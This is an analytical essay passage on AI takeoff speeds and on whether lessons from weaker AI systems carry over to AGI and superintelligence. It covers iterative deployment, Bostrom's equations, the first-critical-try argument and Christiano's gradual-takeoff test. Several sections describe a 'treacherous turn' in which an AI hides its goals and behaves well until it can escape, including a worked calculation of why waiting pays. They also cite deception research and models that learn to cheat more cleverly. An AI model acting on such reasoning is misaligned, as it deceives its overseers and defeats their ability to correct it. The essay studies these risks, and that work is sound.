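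Overseers can also check less of what the system does. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as their capabilities grow. This part of the argument is weaker where a reliable mechanical check exists, as when a proof checker verifies a formal proof, however capable the system that wrote it. No such program can verify that an economic policy will turn out well.

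People have less time to correct mistakes if the AI works much faster than they do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In an early statement about preparing for AGI, OpenAI expected that even a transition that started slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages.

Finally, a system is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. The University of Cambridge essay cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't predict a technology's effects well until it has developed, and by then it is often too late to change them. For example, a hospital can't simply switch off a new system if it has replaced the old one and lost the staff who could run it.

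Three of these steps can be combined in one condition. Let d be the time people need to detect a fault, w the time they need to withdraw or replace the system, and T the time until the damage becomes irreversible. Correction succeeds only if

d + w < T.

Suppose a regulator needs 6 months to prove that a lending system is biased, the bank needs 2 months to go back to human loan officers, and victims can still get compensation for 36 months. Correction takes 8 months, well within the limit. Now suppose that every bank uses a more complex system and has dismissed its loan officers. Detection takes 20 months and withdrawal takes 18, so correction takes 38 months and comes too late, although the bias is no worse. Faster AI would add to the problem by reducing T, the time available for correction. The remaining step, higher cost, determines how much people lose when correction comes too late.

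The argument therefore depends on rates, and AI could improve some of them, for example by detecting faults faster than people can. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, so safeguards will strengthen along with the systems they guard. If detection and replacement speed up more than the damage does, a problem can return at each stage and still become easier to handle.

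### Four problems at three stages

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* divides AI failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society. It describes the risks in each category as ranging from already present to speculative, and from harm to one person to an irrecoverable loss for humanity. This is a short version of the claim that present problems return in harder form. The table follows four more specific problems along a similar scale. Cells marked "inference" extend the pattern beyond what these writers describe.

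| Problem | Narrow AI | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions | Bostrom and Yudkowsky: a bank cannot explain why its system rejects black applicants | Bostrom and Yudkowsky: engineers cannot foresee particular actions, so they must verify the system's aims | Bostrom and Yudkowsky: it has insights that no human-level mind could find or perhaps even represent |
| Unclear responsibility | Bostrom and Yudkowsky: officials let the computer decide in order to avoid blame | Brundage: a system told to make money breaks the law in a way that nobody foresaw | Inference: a court can name the people responsible, but nobody can repair the damage |
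| Misuse | Bostrom and Yudkowsky: smugglers exploit flaws in a luggage scanner | OpenAI: authoritarian states overtake democracies by making better use of AGI | OpenAI: an autocratic regime with a decisive lead does grievous harm to the world |
| Lost work and concentrated ownership | Brundage: relatively few workers lose their jobs | Baum, quoting the writer Martin Ford: it is hard to imagine what jobs would be left | Inference: owners need no workers, and everyone else depends on what the owners or the state will share |

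The columns are ordered by capability, but the problems need not arrive in that order. Brundage thought the most severe economic effects might come after the safety problems.

Misuse fits the recurrence claim best, because the cause at every stage is a person or government with harmful aims. The old remedies may still not be enough. An airport can repair its scanner and call the police, but no higher authority could stop a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence.

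Strict liability, a familiar remedy for unclear responsibility, would still work for at least the step from narrow AI to AGI. Under this rule, an operator pays for the damage even if nobody was at fault. A legislature could apply it to a loan algorithm and to an AGI that breaks the law unexpectedly, since the victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone foresaw the harm. The rule would fail if the damage exceeded what the operator could pay, or if the operator had become too powerful to sue.

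### When retraining stops working

Job loss is a good test of the recurrence claim because its cause is simple. A machine does a task more cheaply than a person, so the employer stops paying the person. Retraining helps as long as the worker can move to a task where people still have an advantage. For example, a translator who loses work to translation software might retrain as a nurse.

A worker's advantage over AI has to be one of cost. Suppose a person charges $30 for an hour of bookkeeping and an AI can do the same work with 50 cents' worth of computing. Clients will pay a person no more than 50 cents for that work, however well trained the person is. But if the same computing could earn $40 designing drugs, its owner would charge $40 for it, and the bookkeeper would keep the client at $30 even though the AI is more skilled. Economists call this comparative advantage. It protects workers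 while computing is scarce, but less so as companies build more chips and the price of computing falls.

Retraining can also fail while people still have an advantage in some jobs. If a translator takes a three-year nursing course and AI becomes cheaper at most of a nurse's work in two, the translator graduates too late. People would be most likely to keep jobs in physical work, while robots lag behind, and in roles where the customer wants a person, such as a priest or an athlete. There might not be enough of these jobs for everyone who needs an income.

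If machines leave people no work that pays a living wage, retraining fails completely because there is no job to retrain for. Income then goes to whoever owns the machines. The University of Cambridge essay warns that unemployment, biased algorithms and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality. Governments would have to redistribute income or ownership, and only some of their present experience would help. For example, an unemployment fund financed by a wage tax would lose its revenue when mass unemployment made it necessary.

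The recurrence claim is correct about job loss, since cheaper machines cause it at every stage. Yet decades of experience with retraining would be poor preparation for the last stage. Even when a problem keeps the same cause, practice with an early remedy is useful later only if the conditions that made the remedy work persist.

### Learning from each system

In its account of safety and alignment, OpenAI says it used to picture the arrival of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, nobody could learn much from weak systems except by treating them with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

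The resulting policy is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems to learn from each before building the next. OpenAI made the best case for it in its earlier statement, arguing that experts have usually been wrong about AI, so planning without experience is unreliable. Gradual releases, it said, let people see the benefits and harms for themselves and give governments time to write rules while the stakes are fairly low. They also reduce how often developers have only one chance to get something right.

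*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the inference that continuous progress is safe. It appeared in a series for individual authors' views and does not speak for the whole institute. Continuous progress can still be fast. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the eventual result to differ from the present more than the present differs from the 1500s. The reply argues that such a change is the opposite of slow, and that predicting a dangerous change does not make it safe.

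The reply slightly overstates OpenAI's claim when it describes it as a prediction of centuries of change in a few years. OpenAI said when the transformation would start, but not when it would be complete. The main objection doesn't depend on this. Iterative deployment works only if each system is similar enough to the next for its lessons to apply and people have enough time to learn them. Continuity makes it more likely that successive systems will be similar, but doesn't guarantee that people will have enough time to learn from each one.

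The MIRI reply also cites OpenAI's 2023 announcement that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are, so existing alignment methods would not work for superintelligence. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help solve this problem but admits that nobody has proved it can. According to the reply, nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it can cause a catastrophe, and a company that bets it will should have to show that it is right. OpenAI's statement is more cautious on one point than the reply suggests, since it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

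OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives each side some evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Careful use revealed a problem while people could still correct it, as iterative deployment is meant to do. But the tests missed the problem because developers had designed them for models that worked for shorter periods, so experience with those models only partly prepared them for the new one.

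Later that year, in August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in part of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, explaining that more capable models are riskier even to develop and test. This is a problem for iterative deployment, because a company cannot learn safely from using a system if the danger begins in training. In September OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

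OpenAI's leaders then proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, they argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Developers could raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew. The proposal accommodates much of MIRI's objection but keeps the idea of learning in steps, because the size of each step would depend on what people had already learned. It does not specify who would enforce the limits.

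### Problems with no present version to enlarge

Another objection to the recurrence claim is that anyone who imagines the future by enlarging present problems will miss those that have no present version. OpenAI, for example, drew up its three kinds of failure from experience with today's systems, and none of them covers harm that people might do to an AI. If future systems can suffer, that would be a serious omission.

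Copying is another example. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that wants as many descendants as possible. If it and all its copies duplicate themselves every hour, there will be more than 16 million of them after a day. Most societies let people decide how many children to have, and rich ones also guarantee every child the basic necessities. The two principles are compatible because human pregnancy lasts nine months and children take many years to grow up. With uploads, the state would have to restrict copying or let some of the copies die for lack of computing power. Studying present AI failures would not reveal this conflict, because it arises from how fast a future population could grow.

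Supporters of the recurrence claim can answer that the present counterpart may lie outside AI. Debates about animal suffering already concern beings whose experience people cannot observe directly, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky apply ordinary moral principles to artificial minds wherever they can. This answer works better for suffering than for copying, since no animal or person can produce millions of identical adults in a day.

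A more practical reply is that problems without a present version are hard to work on. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared fears about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Brundage argued more mildly that people who work on existing problems can be surer that the problems are real and that their work is helping. Researchers who start from the possible properties of future minds have less of that certainty, and the problems they study may never arise. But if they wait for an actual case of mass copying, the number of copies could exceed the capacity of any welfare system within days.

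## Why fast-takeoff accounts expect early lessons to fail

People can learn about a later stage of AI from an earlier one only if the earlier stage lasts long enough to study and its systems behave as later ones will. In fast-takeoff accounts, AI is likely to go from human level to superintelligence in months or less, which may be too short a time for study. In some of these accounts, earlier systems may also look safe for reasons that won't apply to later ones.

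### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He expected machines to then take over every problem in science and technology, so that people would no longer need to work. In his better-known 1965 paper, he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people.

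This doesn't yet show that the machine could improve on itself. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that it could. If people designed the first such machine, it is only as good as human designers can make it, and a better designer could surpass it. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

A series of improvements may fall short of an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good's conclusion therefore depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they come.

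Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he expected machines to design the later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Safety methods that work on the first machine may therefore fail on later ones, whose designs no person chose.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

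dI/dt = O/R,

where I is the system's intelligence and t is time. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the developers, the outside world and the system itself. Bostrom calls the point at which the system starts to supply most of it the "crossover".

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google's employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on web searches, and Google makes searching 10 percent faster. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the improvement barely helps them make the next one.

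Now suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that O = I. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, then

dI/dt = I/k.

The solution is exponential growth, and every doubling takes the same time. But if recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I, then

dI/dt = I²/k.

This is hyperbolic growth again. The time to go from I to 2I is k/(2I), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Successive doublings might take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. The table compares the two cases.

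| Intelligence compared with the start | Months elapsed, constant recalcitrance | Months elapsed, falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 12 | 9 |
| 8 times | 18 | 10.5 |
| 32 times | 30 | 11.6 |
| 1,024 times | 60 | 11.99 |

Suppose, arbitrarily, that superintelligence is ten doublings above human level. With constant recalcitrance, the ten doublings take five years, and the last five of them take two and a half. With falling recalcitrance, all ten take a year, and the last five take about 11 days. In the second case, a regulator that needs eight months to prove a fault and have the system withdrawn could start in month 6 and finish in month 14, two months after superintelligence arrives.

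Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff because it lasts months, and he reserves "fast" for takeoffs that last minutes, hours or days. The total length matters less to the regulator than how little time remains once the trouble becomes obvious.

In a similar example from Bostrom, a system's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable just before month 18. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI's defence of Bostrom's book against the computer scientist Ernest Davis, says that the equations are only illustrative and that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. The argument could instead be about programming ability, provided that better programmers build still better programmers and other skills improve as well.

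### Whether resistance would fall

The equation doesn't specify how recalcitrance behaves, and Bostrom gives several reasons why it might drop at about human level. Programmers might lack one key insight and find it once everything else is ready. Enough computers might already exist to run vast numbers of copies of the new system. The system might also read far faster than a person and, within weeks, absorb a large library that no earlier system could understand.

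The library example is less convincing now than when it was proposed. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers later trained language models on enormous amounts of text, long before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. The hardware argument has a similar weakness, since companies already spend heavily on computing for systems below AGI. A sudden gain is more likely to come from a resource that nobody could use earlier.

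Effort may not speed progress as much as the equation suggests, either. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of technical progress and finds surprisingly little relation between them. This is only one example from another field, and it concerns money rather than machines that can do the research, but it is a reason not to assume that a surge of interest in a promising AI would bring it to the crossover.

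MIRI has a more direct argument that the middle stage will be short. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best in about a year. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game from scratch and far surpassed every human player in three days. Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between an average person and a genius is small compared with the range of possible minds. If so, a general system might cross that gap just as quickly.

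Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. General systems have been more uneven, with some abilities passing the human range long before others. MIRI expects this unevenness in weak AIs but thinks strong ones will leave the human range altogether. The unevenness gives people some time to study partly superhuman systems, but they may misuse that time if they take the weakest skills as a sign that superintelligence is far away.

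### The claim that superintelligence is different

Even a long middle stage would be a poor guide if superintelligence raised different kinds of problems. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argues that it would, calling the ethical issues of superintelligence "quite distinct from any ethical problems arising in current automation and information systems".

Bostrom warns against predicting the arrival of superintelligence from the history of other technologies, because it could differ from them in several ways. Ordinary automation adds a tool to the ones people already have, while a superintelligence could invent most later tools, including weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. It could make its own plans, and people could copy it at almost no cost. It need not share any human motive, and Bostrom thinks its sole aim could be serving humanity or,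 equally, making paperclips. It might avoid common human errors but make others that even the most hapless person never would. It might also appear within days of the first human-level AI.

A superintelligence might prevent any change to its top goal, and even on an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside, it might persuade its handlers to release it. Its designers' main ethical task would therefore become choosing the right goal beforehand, because that goal could last whether it was good or bad.

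Some items on Bostrom's list no longer separate superintelligence from existing systems. Developers already run many copies of one model and let models work alone for long periods, so they can study problems with copying and autonomy now. Bostrom was comparing superintelligence with the automation of 2003, but a comparison with the systems in between is more useful. People might still be unable to correct a mistake in a superintelligence's goals once it is in charge, and this is the part of Bostrom's claim that holds up best.

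The novelty claim doesn't by itself favour delay. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology.

### The treacherous turn

The middle stage could also be misleading. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with unwanted goals behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Turchin and Denkenberger gave the turn its own row in their classification of stages.

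To do this, the AI needs only a goal that it could achieve better later, not malice. Suppose an attempt to escape control today has a 1 percent chance of success. If the AI behaves well instead, its developers have a 90 percent chance of keeping it running and giving it more power, after which an attempt would succeed 80 percent of the time. The AI therefore waits, because waiting gives it a 72 percent chance of success.

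This makes good behaviour weak evidence of alignment. Suppose an aligned system would pass the developers' safety test 99 times in 100 and a patient, misaligned one would pass 98 times. A pass raises the odds that the system is aligned by about 1 percent. Repeating the test helps little if the misaligned system recognises it each time. People could therefore grow confident after years of good behaviour even though they are no safer.

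The scenario requires an AI that has goals beyond its present task, understands that it is being observed, and consistently hides those goals. On the last two points, MIRI cites an early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions in training. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie so that its developers would release it. The experiment shows that a model can conceal an aim, but because the researchers planted the instructions, it does not show that ordinary training would produce an aim the model had reason to hide.

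MIRI warns that the first AIs to attempt deception will be bad at it, which leads some observers to dismiss the danger. But developers can study these AIs before they face ones that deceive well. How much they learn depends partly on how much time they have and what they do with the evidence. They might develop good detection methods in two years, but probably not in two weeks. MIRI argues that if developers simply reject every model whose reasoning looks dangerous, training may favour models that hide such reasoning.

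### Only one first try

*The Problem* also argues that many alignment problems do not appear while systems are too weak to do great harm, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try", without having practised on weaker systems. This argument applies even if no system ever tries to deceive anyone.

MIRI uses human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped them pass on their genes while such food was scarce. Once people could manufacture junk food, the same taste began to damage their health. No test in the old environment would have revealed the problem. Similarly, an AI might acquire a goal that matches its developers' wishes only while its options are limited.

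Yudkowsky and Soares made the first-try argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can test their methods only on systems whose failure people would survive, yet the methods must work the first time a failure would not be survivable. After a bridge collapses, engineers can find out why and build the next one differently. If a superintelligence with the wrong goal takes control, nobody will be able to try again. The MIRI reply to OpenAI rests partly on the same concern.

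This argument also applies to a slow takeoff, because some system must be the first one capable of taking over. Takeoff speed affects how closely the last safe system resembles that first dangerous one. Developers can test their methods on a system almost as strong as the dangerous one if capability rises by 5 percent between releases, but not if it rises fortyfold.

The argument is weaker if no sharp line separates survivable failures from fatal ones. Whether an AI could take over depends on its opponents as well as its ability. A system that could defeat the defences of 2026 might fail in a world full of other AIs nearly as strong, and people could then learn from its attempt. Such a world is harder to arrange in a fast takeoff, because the leading project might finish before its nearest rival had started. MIRI would add that the other AIs would help little if their developers used the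 same faulty methods on all of them.

### Experiments take time

The argument so far assumes that greater intelligence is enough for fast progress. In November 2026, Luuk objected in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence speeds up the choice of what to test, but not the test itself. A superintelligence might think of a promising drug in a second and still have to wait months to see how it affects a patient.

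Luuk models research as a search through many hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis outright. Otherwise it guesses at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

π = β + (1 − β)r.

A superintelligent agent might have β = 0.9 and an ordinary one β = 0.1. If half of all hypotheses are productive, π is 0.95 for the first and 0.55 for the second, so the superintelligent agent searches only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is productive, π is 0.901 and 0.109, and it searches 8.3 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is nine.

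Intelligence therefore helps most where there are many uncertain hypotheses. In the physical world, those cases also require slow experiments. Suppose a new technology needs 20 productive tests, one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, and each test takes three months. The ordinary agent needs about 46 years and the superintelligent one needs five and a half, which is much faster but not a fast takeoff.

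Luuk's simulations follow the same pattern. Superintelligence gave a 1.8-fold advantage in an easy search and a 7.5-fold advantage in one with many useless hypotheses. The advantage grew mostly because the ordinary agent became slower, while the superintelligent agent's time rose only from 12 steps to 13. Each test took 100 times as long in a physical setting as in a digital one, and even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

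These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The limit of nine exists because Luuk gives the ordinary agent a one-in-ten chance of picking the best hypothesis outright. With a baseline a hundred times less intelligent than the superintelligent agent, the simulated advantage reached 55-fold. Luuk also fixes test times, although a better scientist might design one experiment that settles several questions, or run a thousand experiments at once in an automated laboratory. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration rather than a model of real AI systems.

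The basic point doesn't depend on the simulation, and MIRI partly agrees with it in its answer to Davis. MIRI says that if a breakthrough first required a massive particle accelerator, building the accelerator might limit the AI more than its thinking speed would, and people would find the AI easier to monitor.

### An explosion confined to software

The likely reply is that AI research needs few experiments of that kind. Researchers write programs, run them and measure the results, all on computers. If each of the 20 tests took a minute rather than three months, the superintelligent agent would finish in 22 minutes and the ordinary one in about three hours. Luuk accepts that digital fields are an exception, because trial and error there can be fast and run in parallel.

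However, software experiments take time. Training a large model can take months, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how such delays affect the mathematics. It calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Generation times of 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, meet this condition because they add up to 12 months. If every generation takes at least one month, the condition fails, however large each improvement is.

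A minimum time per generation prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it does not make progress gradual. Suppose capability starts at 1, and each generation takes six months and increases capability by the square of its current level. The next four systems have capabilities of 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The last arrives after two years, with no system between 42 and 1,806. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that bigger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do.

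The numbers depend on how capability is measured, so they should not be taken too literally. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The practical question is whether one system differs so much from the last that developers can no longer learn what they need from tests on the earlier one.

After a software explosion, the AI would still have physical work to do before it could build new weapons or factories. Luuk would use that delay to limit what AI systems can reach, for example by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. This could give people months or years to respond. But the delay would come after the middle stage, when the system was already superintelligent. People would have more time to contain it, but they would already have missed the chance to practice on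 weaker systems. If the system was waiting for a better opportunity, it would also behave well throughout the delay.

Much therefore depends on whether software alone can carry AI from human level to superintelligence. If it can, the slow pace of laboratory work still protects people from some consequences of a fast takeoff, but it doesn't give researchers more time to learn from systems in the middle stage. If each step needs new chips or scientific data from the physical world, the middle stage lasts longer and researchers can study its systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts too little time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error", and adds that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence can help with them.

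### Stages without a timetable

A staged model can be right about the order of stages even if a fast takeoff makes its dates useless. Chalmers defines three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that each level leads to the next unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate effort prevents it. He allows decades for each of the last two steps, but the order would be the same if they took days.

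Turchin and Denkenberger's sequence also holds under a fast takeoff, since they assumed one from the start. An AI might skip some of the middle stages, though, because if it becomes overwhelmingly powerful within hours, it may never spend time confined by its creators or hiding on the internet.

In a fast takeoff, the grades in *Levels of AGI* would still describe what a system can do, but the social risks attached to them would not have time to develop. An Expert AGI can't replace workers in one industry after another if a Superhuman one succeeds it the following week. The same problem affects the sequence of training, deployment and diffusion, because a developer might train several new generations before the first had spread through the economy.

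Bostrom's crossover is harder to place in any sequence because it depends on who does the improving rather than on how intelligent the system is. It could come before AGI if a collection of narrower tools took over most AI research. The acceleration would then begin while many people still thought they were in the first stage.

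## Gradual takeoff and AI as a normal technology

People who doubt that AI will transform the world within weeks hold two different views. Supporters of gradual takeoff expect superintelligence, but they think weaker systems will change the economy dramatically in the years before it arrives. Others regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, whose effects depend mainly on how fast people and institutions change. They expect people to stay in control and doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea.

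### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, made the best-known case for gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that supporters of fast and gradual takeoff disagree about what the world will look like just before superintelligence exists more than about what it could do. In a fast takeoff, systems weaker than AGI matter little, and whoever builds the first real AGI overtakes everyone else. In a gradual takeoff, AI changes the world sooner because the weaker systems are already very powerful. Yudkowsky replies to the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

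Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. Christiano expects the slightly worse one to be almost as useful, so economic growth and military power would have risen steeply before the more intelligent one arrives. Developers try to make each system more useful than the last, and qualities that engineers deliberately work on tend to improve steadily.

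Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts sets this test beside Bostrom's definitions of slow, moderate and fast takeoff, which depend on how long the takeoff lasts rather than on whether people would see large effects first. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, which would be hard to miss.

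Even so, a takeoff that passes the test could surprise people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which AI can replace people at everything and AI's output triples each year. In the table's example, people start by producing 100 units a year and increase their output by 2 percent annually.

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth over the year |
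|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 102 | 4 | 106 | 5% |
| 2 | 104 | 12 | 116 | 9% |
| 3 | 106 | 36 | 142 | 23% |
| 4 | 108 | 108 | 216 | 52% |
| 5 | 110 | 325 | 435 | 101% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff barely counts as gradual. But growth in the first year looks like an ordinary boom. A government that waited for growth above 20 percent would not see it until the end of year 3, a year before the one-year doubling began.

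If AI's output grew much faster than this, the takeoff would fail the test. Suppose people's output stays at H, and AI's output, A, multiplies by r each year. A one-year doubling begins when

H + rA = 2(H + A), or A = H/(r − 2).

With r = 3, AI must produce as much as people do before world output can double in a single year. With r = 10, it needs to produce only an eighth as much, so AI would have added 12.5 percent to world output when the doubling began. AI's output would follow a smooth exponential curve throughout, yet the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

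### Whether a slightly weaker AI would do almost as much

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor, but denies that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had an almost identical pile that did not work. AlphaGo added fairly little to earlier techniques but broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but have made no progress toward spaceflight.

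Christiano had already tried to answer the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, whereas AI developers aim at usefulness directly. Chimpanzees' usefulness for building technology was a side effect, and side effects can change abruptly. Yudkowsky replies that the leap from chimpanzees to people still shows a modest change in a mind's design can make it capable in many fields at once. Developers might find such a change before weaker AI transforms the economy.

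Smooth growth in an ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait, while one that is certain it can hide everything has a reason to act. Better technology also may not show up in economic output. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until a superintelligence suddenly ends it.

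Events since 2021 support each of them in part. General models have become more useful with each generation, and people pay for them long before everyone agrees that AGI exists, as Christiano's argument suggests. But no four-year doubling of world output has begun. Output may be a late indicator of danger, because companies that reorganise around a new technology can produce less at first, and an AI could gain control of a government before building any factories.

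### Why gradual does not mean safe

A gradual takeoff changes which preparations are most useful. If the first powerful AI quickly surpasses everything else, its developer's technical choices matter most. With a slower takeoff, people should put more effort into influencing governments and companies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Even a gradual takeoff may leave little time to respond. In a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this path to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Christiano's 2018 essay also warned that a gradual takeoff would last only a few years and that people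 could easily fail to respond well without preparing in advance.

By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed, and saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people have no more power to stop them than a private citizen has to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at about even if developers take the fastest and easiest route. The chance should be lower in practice because developers will not go that fast, but Christiano still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

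Christiano stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion, and the numbers have changed quickly. In September, Christiano gave a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In a mid-November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), the estimate for the coming year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development.

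That last forecast no longer describes a gradual takeoff by Christiano's own test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output in a single year, no four-year doubling would have come first. Developers would still have had several years to learn from increasingly capable systems. But Christiano thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. This is more worrying than the speed for anyone who relies on gradual progress, because experience with weaker systems can reveal a problem years in advance without providing a reliable remedy.

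### A series of changes in place of one step

Genewein and colleagues think AI may keep improving well beyond AGI and bring breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology. Society could then go through a series of transformative changes, rather than the single change that many accounts expect when AGI arrives. Genewein and colleagues do not commit to a gradual takeoff, and they leave open whether the changes would come over months or decades. But their picture implies that society would have to keep adapting after AGI. For example, a government might rebuild its schools and tax system around one generation of AI, only for the next to make them obsolete soon afterwards.

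They describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time:

- scaling, in which developers apply ever more computing power to training, to running copies and to letting each copy reason for longer
- paradigm shifts, in which a new approach to AI replaces the present one
- collectives, in which very large numbers of AI agents achieve together what no single agent could
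- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successors

The third pathway has no close human equivalent. An AI's operators can copy it with all its memories, and the copies can quickly share what each has learned, whereas a company has to train every new employee separately. A weak form of the fourth pathway is probably under way already, because current models help create training data for later ones.

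How much people could learn from one system about the next depends on the pathway. Successive systems would probably resemble each other most under scaling and least after a paradigm shift. In a collective, developers might have tested every model thoroughly, but the danger could come from how the models interact. Even a smooth path from AGI to superintelligence could therefore include a system whose safety developers could not judge from earlier tests.

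Progress could slow for several reasons. Developers may run short of good training data, though Genewein and colleagues think AI systems could replace much of it with data they generate by acting in simulations and the real world. Spending on computers can't keep multiplying every year. More advanced models may need so much computing power that cheaper chips don't let them do more work. In many fields, researchers also have to put in more and more effort to maintain the same rate of progress.

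Another friction may come from how AI forms concepts. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people develop deep concepts partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. An AI that can absorb several books in seconds has less need to summarise the world, so its concepts may be shallower or very different. Training on human writing seems to help, but nobody knows whether it helps enough. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each friction as an open research question.

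### How far to trust tenfold growth

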